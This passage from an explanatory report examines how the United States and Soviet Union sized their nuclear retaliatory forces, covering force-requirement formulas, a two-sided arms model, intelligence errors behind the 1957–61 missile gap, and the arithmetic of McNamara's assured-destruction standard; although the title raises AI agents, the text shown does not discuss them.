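# Why nuclear rivals disagreed about how much retaliatory force was enough, and whether AI agents could repeat the mistake

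## What "enough" retaliatory force means

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making the attacker expect retaliation whose damage would outweigh any gain from attacking. The United States and the Soviet Union both relied on it during the Cold War, so each had to decide how many weapons it needed for that threat. They reached different answers, and each misread the other's. Whether either built too many weapons depends on what "enough" means. Deciding what is enough requires several separate estimates, and each can be wrong independently of the others.

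A first strike is a nuclear attack by the side that starts the war. Planners can aim it at the rival's weapons and command posts, which the University of Illinois' *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions* calls counterforce targeting, or at its cities and industry, which is known as countervalue targeting. A side that hopes to survive a war it starts has to attempt counterforce, because any weapon it fails to destroy may land on its own cities. The victim's second-strike force consists of the weapons it can still deliver after the attack, and its threat of retaliation depends on these alone.

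Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, pressed this point when most Western commentators thought that a few hydrogen bombs on each side would keep the peace by themselves. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed a journalist's claim that ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy who had ten thousand missiles. He calculated that each bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving such an enemy's attack, even if the ten were kept in very strong shelters at separate bases. Matching the rival's weapons one for one would not solve the problem either, because a single old bomb could destroy many modern aircraft on the ground. According to The Defense Post (2024), the Minuteman and Polaris missiles, which the United States deployed from 1960 onwards, soon made his alarm about American forces out of date. His distinction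 between the weapons a state owns and those it could still deliver after an attack has lasted.

### The one-sided calculation

Suppose that a planner knows how much retaliatory damage a given rival would find too high a price for attacking. This amount is the rival's deterrence threshold. The size of the force then follows by division:

weapons needed = threshold damage ÷ (damage per arriving weapon × share surviving × reliability × share penetrating defences)

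Each factor in the divisor stands for a way in which a weapon can fail to count. Wohlstetter described the same sequence as a set of hurdles. A retaliatory force must survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy the target in spite of shelters, and a weapon that clears all of these but one contributes nothing. (He put another hurdle before them, safe peacetime operation at a bearable cost, which has no place in the formula.)

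In *On Stability in Deterrent Races*, Hoag (1961) supposed that a missile had a 0.8 chance of destroying an undefended city, after allowing for unreliability and inaccuracy, and that a defence stopped three missiles in ten. A missile fired at a defended city then has a 0.56 chance of destroying it. If we also assume, for illustration, that the rival's threshold is the loss of 56 cities and that half of the retaliating force survives the first strike, the planner needs 56 ÷ (0.56 × 0.5), or 200 weapons. If only a tenth of the force survives, the planner needs 1,000.

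The other factors can change the result just as much. In Wohlstetter's example, five half-megaton weapons would kill half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000. Blast shelters would raise the requirement to about 60 weapons, and deep rock shelters might raise it to more than a thousand. Simple division also overstates what large forces can do, because it counts each extra weapon as worth as much as the last. On Hoag's figures, a city has a 44 per cent chance of escaping one missile and an 8.5 per cent chance of escaping three, so the third missile adds much less than the first.

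Cautious assumptions also compound in the formula. Suppose a planner in the 200-weapon case raises the threshold by a quarter, from 56 cities to 70, and lowers the estimates of survival, penetration and the chance of destroying the target by a fifth each. Each change looks modest, but together they raise the requirement to nearly 490 weapons.

The divisor describes physical things. Engineers can fire test missiles and measure how often they fail, and intelligence services can study the rival's radars, though no one can rehearse the whole war. No test can establish that 56 cities is the right numerator, because that figure is a guess about what the rival's leaders would refuse to lose, even if planners record it as a fact about targets.

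In *How Much is Enough?*, the American strategist Keith Payne (2010) accepts that planners must match weapons to targets, but argues that no number of weapons has a predictable deterrent effect, because the effect depends on the opponent's values, stakes and tolerance for risk. He directs this objection at the method Robert McNamara used as Secretary of Defense in the 1960s, when Washington defined "enough" as the ability to destroy a stated share of Soviet population and industry. He also quotes the opposite view, that ten to a hundred survivable warheads should deter any rational leader, because a hundred delivered warheads would destroy Russian or Chinese society and ten could kill more people than any country has lost in any earlier war. Payne's objection is sound as far as it goes, but it gives no more support to a large arsenal than to a small one, because if the threshold is unknown,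 a hundred warheads might be enough.

Evidence about the threshold for deterrence tends to be indirect. Wohlstetter pointed to the Second World War, in which the Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people and from which, in his view, it recovered extremely well. He inferred that Moscow might judge a smaller loss bearable. The inference is weak on its own, because the losses a country endured after being invaded are poor evidence of the losses its leaders would accept to start a war. Separately, Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on comparative risks. Leaders who expect a disastrous defeat, a revolt among their satellites or an attack on themselves may accept retaliation that they would reject in calmer times, so the threshold can change even if neither side's weapons do.

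### The two-sided model

The one-sided calculation treats the surviving share as given. In practice it depends on how many weapons the rival can aim at one's own, and the rival is doing the same sum. A small model captures the interaction. It is this report's own illustration, and it has close relatives in the literature. Side A builds

xA = T + k·xB

where xA and xB are the two forces, T is the surviving force that A thinks will deter B, and k is the number of A's weapons that each of B's weapons can destroy. If B fires everything at A's forces, A loses k·xB weapons and keeps T. In the example above, T is 56 ÷ 0.56, or 100 weapons. Side B builds by the same rule, xB = T + k·xA.

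Suppose each side wants 100 weapons to survive a first strike (T = 100), and each attacking weapon destroys half a weapon on average (k = 0.5). If A starts with 100 weapons, B could lose 50, so it builds 150. A could now lose 75, so it goes to 175. B then goes to 187.5 and A to 193.75, and the increases keep halving as both forces approach 200. With 200 weapons each, either side could strike first with its whole force and destroy 100 weapons, but the other 100 would survive. In general, each side settles at T ÷ (1 − k). As k approaches 1, this number grows without limit, and when k is 1 or more, no pair of forces gives both sides enough survivors.

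Neither side in the baseline makes a mistake, yet each owns 200 weapons, twice what it would need if the other could not attack them. Each needs the additional hundred because its weapons are vulnerable, so only a force larger than 200 counts as overbuilding here.

Waddell (1961), in *A Strategic Force Deterrence Model*, published an equation of the same form and credited it to Dalimil Kybal of the Lockheed Aircraft Company. A state needs enough force for the retaliatory strike plus the force that the first attack would destroy. Waddell drew each side's requirement as a line on a graph of the two arsenals. When the forces are hard to destroy, the lines cross, and there is a region beyond the crossing where whichever side attacks first will suffer intolerable damage. When the forces are easy to destroy, there is a region where either side can disarm the other by attacking first, and building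 more weapons there only increases the danger. He warned that the lines are blurred in practice. Their starting points (the counterpart of T) are uncertain because the choice of an intolerable level of damage is largely arbitrary, and their slopes (the counterpart of k) are uncertain because nobody knows exactly how many weapons an attack would destroy.

An older relative comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who tried to describe the arms race before the First World War in a pair of equations. With the letters changed to avoid confusion, one of them reads

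dxA/dt = m·xB − a·xA + g

In Richardson's model, A's arms grow in reaction to B's (m), shrink under the burden of A's own (a), and rise or fall by a constant he called grievance (g). When growth stops, xA = g/a + (m/a)xB, which has the same form as the model above, though its terms have different meanings. Richardson said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The economist Michael Intriligator later derived equations of this type from optimal strategies in a nuclear war, so they can also describe the behavior of people who do stop to think.

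However, the equations have a poor record of explaining actual arms races. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reports that most surveys find only limited evidence for a stable relation of this kind in data on military spending or capability. He also notes that some critics attribute armament mainly to forces inside each country. Two arsenals can grow together without either country reacting to the other. The model used here therefore calculates how much force a stated set of beliefs would justify, but doesn't establish whether any country built its arsenal for that reason.

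It also leaves out cost and time. A government that can't afford 200 weapons may build fewer. In a formal model by the political scientist Fearon, states may even fight at the outset because building up to a stable balance would not be worth the expense. Weapons take years to build, so a planner must guess at the rival's future force as well as its present one. And k is not constant. Hoag observed that an attacker with a large advantage will start to aim several missiles at each target, and so destroy fewer targets per missile. He also noted that at the same survival rate, a larger force has more weapons left. He therefore thought that calculations at high force levels were less sensitive to intelligence errors.

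### Where error can enter

There are four quantities that A can misjudge.

1. The rival's force, xB. If B has 200 weapons and A credits it with 400, A builds 300. B, which counts correctly, then needs 250. A bad estimate on one side costs money on both.
2. The rival's threshold, which A converts into T. B's leaders might shrink from losing ten cities while A plans to destroy 56, or they might accept losses that A thinks unbearable.
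3. The rival's power to destroy one's weapons, k. It depends on accuracy, on shelters and warning, and on the plan of attack. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found that the types and posture of forces affected stability more than total numbers did, which makes k at least as important to estimate as xB.
4. The rival's sizing rule, the rule by which it decides that its force is large enough. The model gives both sides an absolute rule: each wants a set amount of surviving force and then stops, apart from replacing what the other could destroy. A rival with a relative rule wants a certain ratio to the other side's force.

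A government can underestimate or overestimate k. Wohlstetter complained about Western writers who assumed that Soviet bombers would come over the Arctic, through the radar line best placed to detect them. Such assumptions, which he called "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies", make k too small. A nervous government has reason to prefer an overestimate, which wastes money, to an underestimate, which may invite an attack.

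A mistake about how a rival decides the size of its force is harder to notice than a miscount of its weapons. Wohlstetter (1974) suggested that a government might like a favourable ratio of forces without being willing to do whatever it took to get one, and might pursue that ratio if it expected no response from the other side. He offered this as a partial explanation of why the Soviet Union deployed more missiles than the United States had. An American who thought Moscow was following an absolute rule would see the extra missiles as more than deterrence required, and might look for a more sinister purpose.

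American behaviour was no easier to interpret from outside. Under the theory of mutually assured destruction, once both arsenals can survive an attack, further weapons are useless. In *The Revolution that Failed*, Green observes that the United States nonetheless spent the later Cold War acquiring weapons that could destroy hardened Soviet missile sites. He attributes this to a balance that was more delicate and easier to misunderstand than the theory implied. In the terms used here, k had not fallen safely to zero, or at least the governments concerned did not believe it had.

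### Mirror-imaging, missing data and exaggeration

When A does not know one of these quantities, it has to make an assumption, and the easiest one is that B is like itself. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA, 1999) defines mirror-imaging as filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in the same circumstances. Here the term covers any assumption that a rival reasons, values things or builds forces as one would oneself. Mirror-imaging can distort A's count of B's force if A expects B to build everything A would build in B's position. It distorts A's estimates of the threshold and the sizing rule more, because there is less evidence to correct them.

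Lack of data is a different problem with a different remedy. Heuer distinguishes analysis whose accuracy depends mainly on the data, such as judging an army division's readiness by agreed procedures, from analysis whose accuracy depends mainly on the analyst's picture of how things work. Satellite photographs can correct a wrong missile count, but they do much less to correct a mistaken idea of what the missiles are for, because the analyst interprets each new photograph in light of that idea. Heuer cites an experiment in which eight experienced horse-racing handicappers predicted the results of 40 past races with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 items of information about each horse. As they received more information, their confidence rose but their average accuracy stayed the same. The group was very small, but Heuer reports similar results from other fields.

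His example of mirror-imaging is from 1977, when American agencies had signs of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts tended to dismiss this evidence because, judging South African interests from an American perspective, they thought Pretoria had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful.

The failure to foresee India's nuclear tests of May 1998 had more mixed causes. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, blames analysts' persistent tendency to discount acts that seem irrational to them. India's new governing party had, after all, promised in its manifesto to "induct" nuclear weapons. But Indian officials had also hidden their preparations from satellites, and American agencies had collected more imagery than they had people to read. The analysts' bias and the problems with satellite imagery were separate,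 so fixing one would not have fixed the other.

Deliberate exaggeration differs from both because the person exaggerating does not believe the figure, or does not care whether it is true. An air force that wants more bombers has a motive to overstate how many the enemy has. Green describes similar explanations, in which military organisations and hawkish factions pushed American nuclear policy towards competition for the sake of autonomy, money or ideology. He objects that scholars often applied these explanations after the fact and seldom investigated them fully. A builds the same 300 weapons whether it has miscounted B's force, assumed that B is like itself, or inflated the threat to win a budget, so a historian cannot identify the cause from the size of the arsenal. That requires the private estimates as well as the public ones, and some record of the reasoning behind them.

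## 1957–1961: The missile gap

The missile gap was the mistaken belief, held by many Americans in the late 1950s, that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States, perhaps enough to destroy American bombers on the ground. The American government has since declassified the estimates behind this belief, including the dissents and much of the reasoning, so historians can compare what analysts believed in private with what politicians said in public.

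The missile gap followed an earlier scare about bombers. At a panel discussion published as the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said that Soviet pilots at a 1955 air show repeatedly flew the same bombers past Western attachés, who counted them each time. American analysts also measured the floor space of Soviet bomber factories, and forecast about 500 bombers by 1961. Fred Kaplan, a journalist who has written a history of nuclear strategy, told the same panel that CIA economists then showed that the factories could not be building so many. When Soviet ICBM tests began, analysts took them as the explanation for the missing bombers and applied the forecast of 500 to missiles instead.

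### The estimates

Moscow announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. American analysts had expected a usable Soviet ICBM in 1960 or 1961, but they now moved the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. They had little evidence. In March 1957 they had conceded in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* that "positive intelligence is minimal" on the subject.

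A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the agreed judgment of the American intelligence agencies, with dissents noted. In a special NIE of December 1957 (CIA 1957), the agencies judged that Moscow could have 100 ICBMs a year after the first entered service, and 500 after two or at most three years. They thought the Soviet programme might already be on a "crash" basis. A new estimate replaced this one in August 1958 (now in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*). Howard Stoertz, one of the CIA officers responsible for the estimates, wrote in a 1968 review that the estimators retreated from the earliest dates over the next two years, and that the retreat was intentionally gradual (in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, 1970).

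A panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test flights by the summer of 1959, but there had been only 25. The panel therefore concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme and called its pace "deliberate", according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter. The panel still thought that Moscow might have as many as 400 or 500 missiles in service by late 1962.

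The most important estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, followed in February 1960. The agencies forecast 140–200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961, with the Army and Navy at the bottom of the range and the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force near the top. The Air Force dissented mainly about what would come later. Its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, thought Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not be satisfied with a force for deterrence and preemption (striking first in the belief that the rival is about to strike).

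By August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a single forecast, and their estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes. In September 1961 they cut their estimate of Soviet launchers then in service to 10–25. The Air Force still put the mid-1961 figure at about 50, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961).

The last column below mostly gives the number of launchers that American analysts established later in the 1960s, as Parkinson and Potter report it.

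| Date | Source | Forecast | Later knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Special NIE 11-10-57, CIA | Up to 10 prototype ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959; 100 a year later; 500 two or at most three years after the first | No ICBM on duty until January 1960; 4 launchers in mid-1961 |
| August 1958 | NIE 11-5-58, State Department | Replaced the December estimate, at the start of a gradual retreat from its dates | As above |
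| February 1960 | NIE 11-8-59, State Department | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961, 250–350 in mid-1962, 350–450 in mid-1963. Air Force: 185, 385 and 640 | 4, 38 and 91 |
| August 1960 | NIE 11-8-60, Parkinson and Potter | ICBMs by mid-1963: 400 (Director of Central Intelligence), 700 (Air Force), 200 (Army and Navy) | 91 |
| June 1961 | NIE 11-8-61, Parkinson and Potter | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961. Air Force: at least 120. Army and Navy: "a few" | 4 |
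| September 1961 | NIE 11-8/1-61, Parkinson and Potter | 10–25 launchers in service, with little growth in the coming months | 4 in mid-1961; the CIA later lowered the 10–25 |

In 1957 the analysts counted missiles, but from February 1960 they gave priority to launchers, since a missile without a launcher cannot be fired in the first salvo. The estimates also shifted from what Moscow could do to what it probably would do. Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, drew attention to this shift in January 1960, and senators who had heard the older numbers suspected that the administration had changed the measure to make the gap disappear.

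### Why Moscow had so few

The usual count of Soviet ICBMs in 1961 is four. Day gives that number in *Of myths and missiles*, and Parkinson and Potter give four launchers for both mid-1960 and mid-1961. Greg Thielmann, a former intelligence official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the first missile went on duty in January 1960 and that Moscow had deployed only two by the end of that year.

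These figures may differ because they count different things. American analysts sometimes included launchers at the Soviet test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan. In a later estimate published by the State Department, they added 20 to 25 launchers there to the total. In 1960 the US Army argued that any Soviet ICBM ready that January would probably have to be launched from research facilities rather than an operational base. Disagreement over when a launcher became operational may explain the rest of the difference. Whichever count is right, the lowest February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high.

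The first Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, was a good rocket but impractical as a weapon because it weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous support facilities and burned super-cooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. According to Stoertz, American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to field only a few and move ahead with a better missile. Its successor, the SS-7, was smaller and used storable fuel.

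The switch to a new missile probably took longer than Moscow wanted. In October 1960 an SS-7 exploded at Tyuratam during its first test. The explosion killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, and intelligence agents later reported hundreds of dead and injured. The test range closed for three months.

Naftali, who has worked on the Soviet leadership's records, told the JFK Library panel that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, decided in late 1959 that the military was taking too much from the consumer economy. Khrushchev chose to cut conventional forces and invest in missiles that would take years to arrive. He accepted that the Soviet Union would be weaker than the United States in the meantime, at a time when Washington was preparing for the Soviets to pull ahead.

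Khrushchev hid Soviet inferiority by boasting. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and he liked to say that its factories turned out missiles like sausages. When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power. He may also have known what Americans believed. The historian John Prados told the panel that Moscow had recruited William Whalen, an officer on the Joint Chiefs' staff with access to the NIEs.

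Khrushchev's claims influenced US intelligence estimates. In a June 1959 paper, CIA analysts accepted the announcement of mass production as fact. In a 1960 update of their technical estimates, also titled *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (State Department), the agencies admitted that an exhaustive search had not established a production rate or found any operational site away from the test range. They still believed that series production was under way, because the successful test flights made Khrushchev's claim credible.

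### Estimating without photographs

Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the NIEs, described the analysts' difficulty in an unpublished note of February 1961, which the CIA later filed with Stoertz's review. They could follow Soviet test flights, so they felt fairly sure of the missile's range, propulsion and warhead weight, but their evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". Kent would have preferred to give no numbers, but he considered the missile too important to American security to leave them out.

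Some of the estimates were based on production capacity. Parkinson and Potter explain that the low end of the February 1960 range matched the output of one assembly plant, and the high end that of two. Analysts argued over how much floor space a missile needed. Such calculations give an upper limit on how many missiles a country can build, but little evidence of how many it has chosen to build.

To judge what Moscow intended to build, not just what it could build, the estimators asked what a sensible Soviet planner would want. They calculated that Moscow would need 400–500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging the bases of Strategic Air Command (the American nuclear bomber force) and unprotected missile sites. Even then, bombers already in the air, the few protected missiles, and ships and submarines would retaliate. Building a force of that size would require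 a crash programme, of which there was no sign, and would still not give Moscow decisive superiority. The majority therefore concluded that Moscow was aiming for a smaller force, large enough for deterrence and preemption.

The Americans estimated the Soviet force by doing the previous section's two-sided calculation from Moscow's side, which meant guessing the rule Moscow would use to size it. If they guessed the wrong rule, their count would be wrong too, however careful the arithmetic. The estimators warned in their foreword, which the State Department reproduces, that their results were especially sensitive to differences between their assumptions and those of Soviet planners.

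Walsh used the same method but argued that Soviet leaders would want a larger margin, because they would see that their calculations might be mistaken and that the West might strike first. He forecast that the Soviets would have 880 launchers in mid-1964. The majority and the Air Force shared the evidence and most of the method, so much of the difference between their later figures came from disagreement about how large a force would satisfy Moscow.

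Third, the estimators used what they called "US analogy". In the 1960 update, the phrase referred to how they estimated accuracy and reliability. They had little data on Soviet guidance, so they relied on the general state of the art and on American experience. They estimated a circular error probable (the radius within which half the missiles land) of about three nautical miles under operational conditions. Such figures affected the force forecasts indirectly, because the number of missiles needed to destroy an airbase depends on how often a missile works and how close it lands.

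The analogy led to the opposite conclusion when applied to construction. American contractors told the CIA what it took to deploy missiles in the United States. Roland Inlow, who led the agency's missile branch, calculated that deploying 500 Soviet ICBMs on the forecast schedule would require hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps half a million, and many factories. Nobody had seen construction on that scale. By April 1960, a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. It rated four others as possible and none as probable.

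Inlow and his colleagues could partly explain the lack of evidence, because large areas of the Soviet Union remained unphotographed, but they could not explain why there were no other traces of such an effort. The Air Force thought American intelligence was missing the evidence. Most analysts took a position between these two. According to Stoertz, they decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean a lack of deployment. That is logically correct, but half a million builders should leave traces, so analysts should have lowered the forecast faster when they found none.

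### Was it mirror-imaging?

Mirror-imaging explains some of the error. According to Parkinson and Potter, the major flaw of the February 1960 estimate was that analysts did not know the Soviet Union had decided to limit the SS-6. The United States had begun deploying its first ICBM, the Atlas, in September 1959 although better missiles were in development, and American analysts expected the Soviet Union to do the same. They also assumed that Soviet planners would calculate target damage much as American planners did. But the Soviet Union kept testing the SS-6, which gave analysts a separate reason to expect deployment, so they might have made the same forecast without considering American practice.

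Kaplan told the panel that nearly everyone in American intelligence believed Moscow wanted the means to threaten a first strike. Naftali reads the Soviet records as showing that Khrushchev's government sought no such capability and feared an American attack. If he is right, a little more mirror-imaging would have helped Americans judge Soviet motives, because they understood the fear of a surprise attack very well.

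The error required missing data, and the forecasts fell sharply once photographs arrived. But missing data alone doesn't explain why every agency's forecast before mid-1961 was too high, since it should also have produced some that were too low.

British analysts worked from raw intelligence very similar to the Americans', perhaps the same, but they made different assumptions, and their estimates of the Soviet ICBM force came closer to the truth. *Living in the Shadow* (O'Daly, 2016) quotes from the papers of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assessed Soviet ballistic missiles in general. In early 1958 the committee thought Moscow could manufacture as many as it needed, but it also noted that there was no evidence of production rates, locations or military units, or of how Moscow meant to use its missiles.

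British estimates were much less reliable for shorter-range missiles, the kind that threatened Britain. In 1959 the committee inferred from rail wagons seen in East Germany that there was enough liquid oxygen to operate 100 Soviet missiles with a range of about 650 nautical miles. It thought Moscow might have 700 or 800 of them. A few months later, the United States estimated 250 missiles of roughly that range for mid-1960. The British record is therefore no reason to think London's methods were better in general. Each government may have been most inclined to overestimate the weapons that could reach it first, but two cases are too few to establish that.

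Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* notes that the American services knew forecasts of Soviet weapons would affect their shares of the defence budget. The Air Force stood to gain from high forecasts because it would operate the American bombers and ICBMs. Its forecasts were the highest, while those of the Army and Navy, which would gain little from a larger missile programme, were the lowest. The Air Force did not share its list of suspected launch sites until an interagency committee, chaired by an Air Force colonel, formally requested it.

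Institutional interest doesn't explain the forecast that mattered most, the one for mid-1961. The Air Force predicted 185 launchers, within the majority's range of 140–200, and the State Department, which had no missiles to buy, was also at the high end. Institutional interest better fits the forecasts for later years, such as mid-1963, for which the Air Force predicted 640 launchers and the majority 350–450. It also fits the Air Force's refusal to accept the September 1961 figure. But an honest belief that Moscow wanted superiority would have led the Air Force to the same numbers.

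An air force may also have reason to understate a threat. In a 1960 review of British military intelligence, Field Marshal Sir Gerald Templer doubted that any air force could be objective about a weapon that threatened its reason for existing. O'Daly takes him to mean that the Royal Air Force might understate the threat from Soviet missiles to keep its bombers in service longer. The Air Ministry rejected Templer's charge as a slur.

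Most of Khrushchev's boasting followed the December 1957 forecast of 500 missiles, so his bluff did not start the error. But it helped keep the forecasts high in 1959 and 1960, when the test range was active and the rest of the country appeared empty of missiles. Naftali thinks the bluff also harmed Moscow by encouraging the Americans to build more.

Electoral politics did far more to spread the alarm than to shape the secret estimates. Democrats stood to gain by claiming that President Eisenhower, a Republican, had neglected the country's defences, and Air Force officers leaked their high estimates to sympathetic journalists. Eisenhower could not reply fully without revealing how the United States had gathered its intelligence. In July 1960 Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, briefed John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate. Day reports that when Kennedy asked how the United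 States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. In October Kennedy was still saying on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s, and the official forecasts did not clearly contradict him. But Thielmann points out that much of the public debate compared missiles that Moscow might build with missiles that Washington had already planned.

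Missing data made a large error possible, but analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force mainly because of what they believed about Soviet aims. They assumed that a hostile government with a working ICBM and the factories to produce it would build many as soon as it could. Few seriously considered that Soviet leaders might prefer to wait for a better missile and bluff in the meantime.

### How photography settled the question

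The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed the Tyuratam range in August 1957 but never covered most of the areas where Moscow might have placed missiles. Eisenhower suspended the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected ICBM sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights over the Soviet Union then stopped for good. Parkinson and Potter believe the downed plane would have found launch facilities at both sites, and perhaps signs of the newer missile.

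Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite programme, returned usable film that August. Its pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but the first successful mission covered more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights, according to Bird and Bird. Coverage mattered most because analysts needed pictures of nearly every possible location to show that Moscow had very few missiles. In December 1960 a satellite photographed an ICBM site for the first time, and in June and July 1961 others photographed two complexes under construction.

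Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the Americans and British, told them in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev's ICBM force hardly existed but would grow, because the whole economy was working towards it. His word alone could not have ended the dispute, but it agreed with the photographs and with what analysts had pieced together about the October explosion. In early September the Hyland panel concluded that Moscow had no more than 25 operational launch pads, too few for an adequate first strike, and the NIE of 21 September followed. Four days later Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had promoted the idea of a missile gap, published the estimate's main finding.

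By then Washington had acted on the earlier forecasts. Bird and Bird report that after the Soviet successes of 1957 the government began or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at the same time. The United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during these years. According to Kaplan, senior officials recognised this around March 1961, so a mistaken count cannot by itself explain the later choice of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

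In terms of the two-sided model, Washington misjudged the size of its rival's force. Suppose again that side A wants 100 weapons to survive a first strike and that each attacking missile destroys half a weapon. A needs 102 weapons if the Soviets have four launchers, but if it wrongly expects 200 launchers, it builds 200 weapons, 98 more than it needs.

How long those 98 remain surplus depends on what the rival does next. In the later estimate published by the State Department, American analysts put the Soviet force in mid-1964 at 205–235 launchers, slightly above the top of the February 1960 estimate's range for mid-1961. A country that had prepared for 200 launchers in 1961 would have been about three years early.

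## 1961–1968: How Washington calculated assured destruction

By the autumn of 1961 American officials knew that Moscow had very few ICBMs, but they still had to decide how many missiles the United States needed. Robert McNamara, who had become Secretary of Defense that January, wanted an answer he could defend with arithmetic. His aide Alain Enthoven later told an interviewer that before McNamara, the Joint Chiefs of Staff worked out military requirements without considering money, and the Pentagon's comptroller considered only money. McNamara created a Systems Analysis Office under Enthoven to consider military requirements and cost together.

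This work led to the standard that McNamara called assured destruction. Under this standard, the United States had enough nuclear weapons if it could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy 20–25 per cent of the Soviet population and 50 per cent of Soviet industry.

### The damage curve

Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith later published the calculation in a book, which the State Department's historians summarise in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. They counted in one-megaton equivalents, because the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its explosive yield:

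equivalent megatons = number of warheads × (yield in megatons)^(2/3)

An eight-megaton bomb therefore counts as four, while eight one-megaton bombs count as eight.

On their figures, 100 equivalents delivered after a Soviet attack would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industrial capacity. Delivering 200 would raise those shares to 21 and 72 per cent, enough to meet both parts of the criterion, although the second hundred would add much less damage than the first.

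The returns fell because Soviet industry was concentrated in a limited number of cities. The 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* estimated that the 170 largest cities held about 80 per cent of the country's industrial floor space, but only about 50 million of its 210 million people. If industry was still distributed this way a few years later, 200 warheads would have destroyed about nine-tenths of the industry in those cities. Going from 200 to 400 could destroy only a few more percentage points of Soviet industry, and the additional deaths would have to come from smaller and smaller towns or from fallout. Enthoven and Smith judged that returns at these higher levels diminished sharply compared with the expense.

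McNamara used the larger number in public. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), he said that 400 American weapons, averaging more than a megaton each, could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. This exceeds the criterion for population and just meets it for industry. The industrial figure doesn't fit Enthoven and Smith's, on which 100 equivalents would destroy more than half of industry. McNamara may have been giving round minimum figures, or his staff may have changed its assumptions. Such changes made a large difference. In the 1961 memorandum, assuming fallout shelters for part of the Soviet population lowered the middle estimate of deaths from 32 to 26 per cent. The figure of 400 is best understood as more than enough to meet the criterion.

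According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), McNamara's staff planned to give bombers, land-based missiles and submarine-launched missiles each enough warheads to deliver 400 equivalent megatons. The three forces had different weaknesses. Better air defences might stop the bombers, more accurate Soviet missiles might destroy Minuteman in its silos, and a new way of tracking submarines might expose Polaris, but all three were unlikely to fail at once. If each force could meet the assured-destruction criterion alone, the threat of retaliation would survive the failure of the other two. If all three worked as planned, however, they would deliver 1,200 equivalent megatons, six times the 200 that met the criterion on Enthoven and Smith's figures.

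### Where the percentages came from

Enthoven and Smith called the percentages a judgment that McNamara made and that the President, Congress and apparently the public accepted. William Kaufmann, another of McNamara's advisers, called assured destruction a "white lie" and "a device to try to fend off the Air Force" in a 1996 interview quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

In Kaufmann's account, the trouble began when McNamara tried a strategy of attacking Soviet forces and sparing cities, at least at first. After McNamara described it in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962, the leaders of Strategic Air Command asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara kept asking Kaufmann what the upper limit was, and basing the requirement on destroying cities gave him one. Kaufmann was recalling events from more than thirty years earlier, but documents from the time support his main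 point, that the standard did not determine the size of the forces.

Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011) that McNamara first set the requirement at killing 25–30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroying two-thirds of industry, and later lowered both figures. If the figures had measured what Soviet leaders would refuse to lose, lowering them should have required evidence that those leaders had become easier to deter. Neither Krepon nor Kaufmann mentions any. The figures described what American weapons could do at a cost that Washington thought reasonable. They were a guess at what would deter Moscow only in the sense that Americans found it hard to imagine a government accepting such losses.

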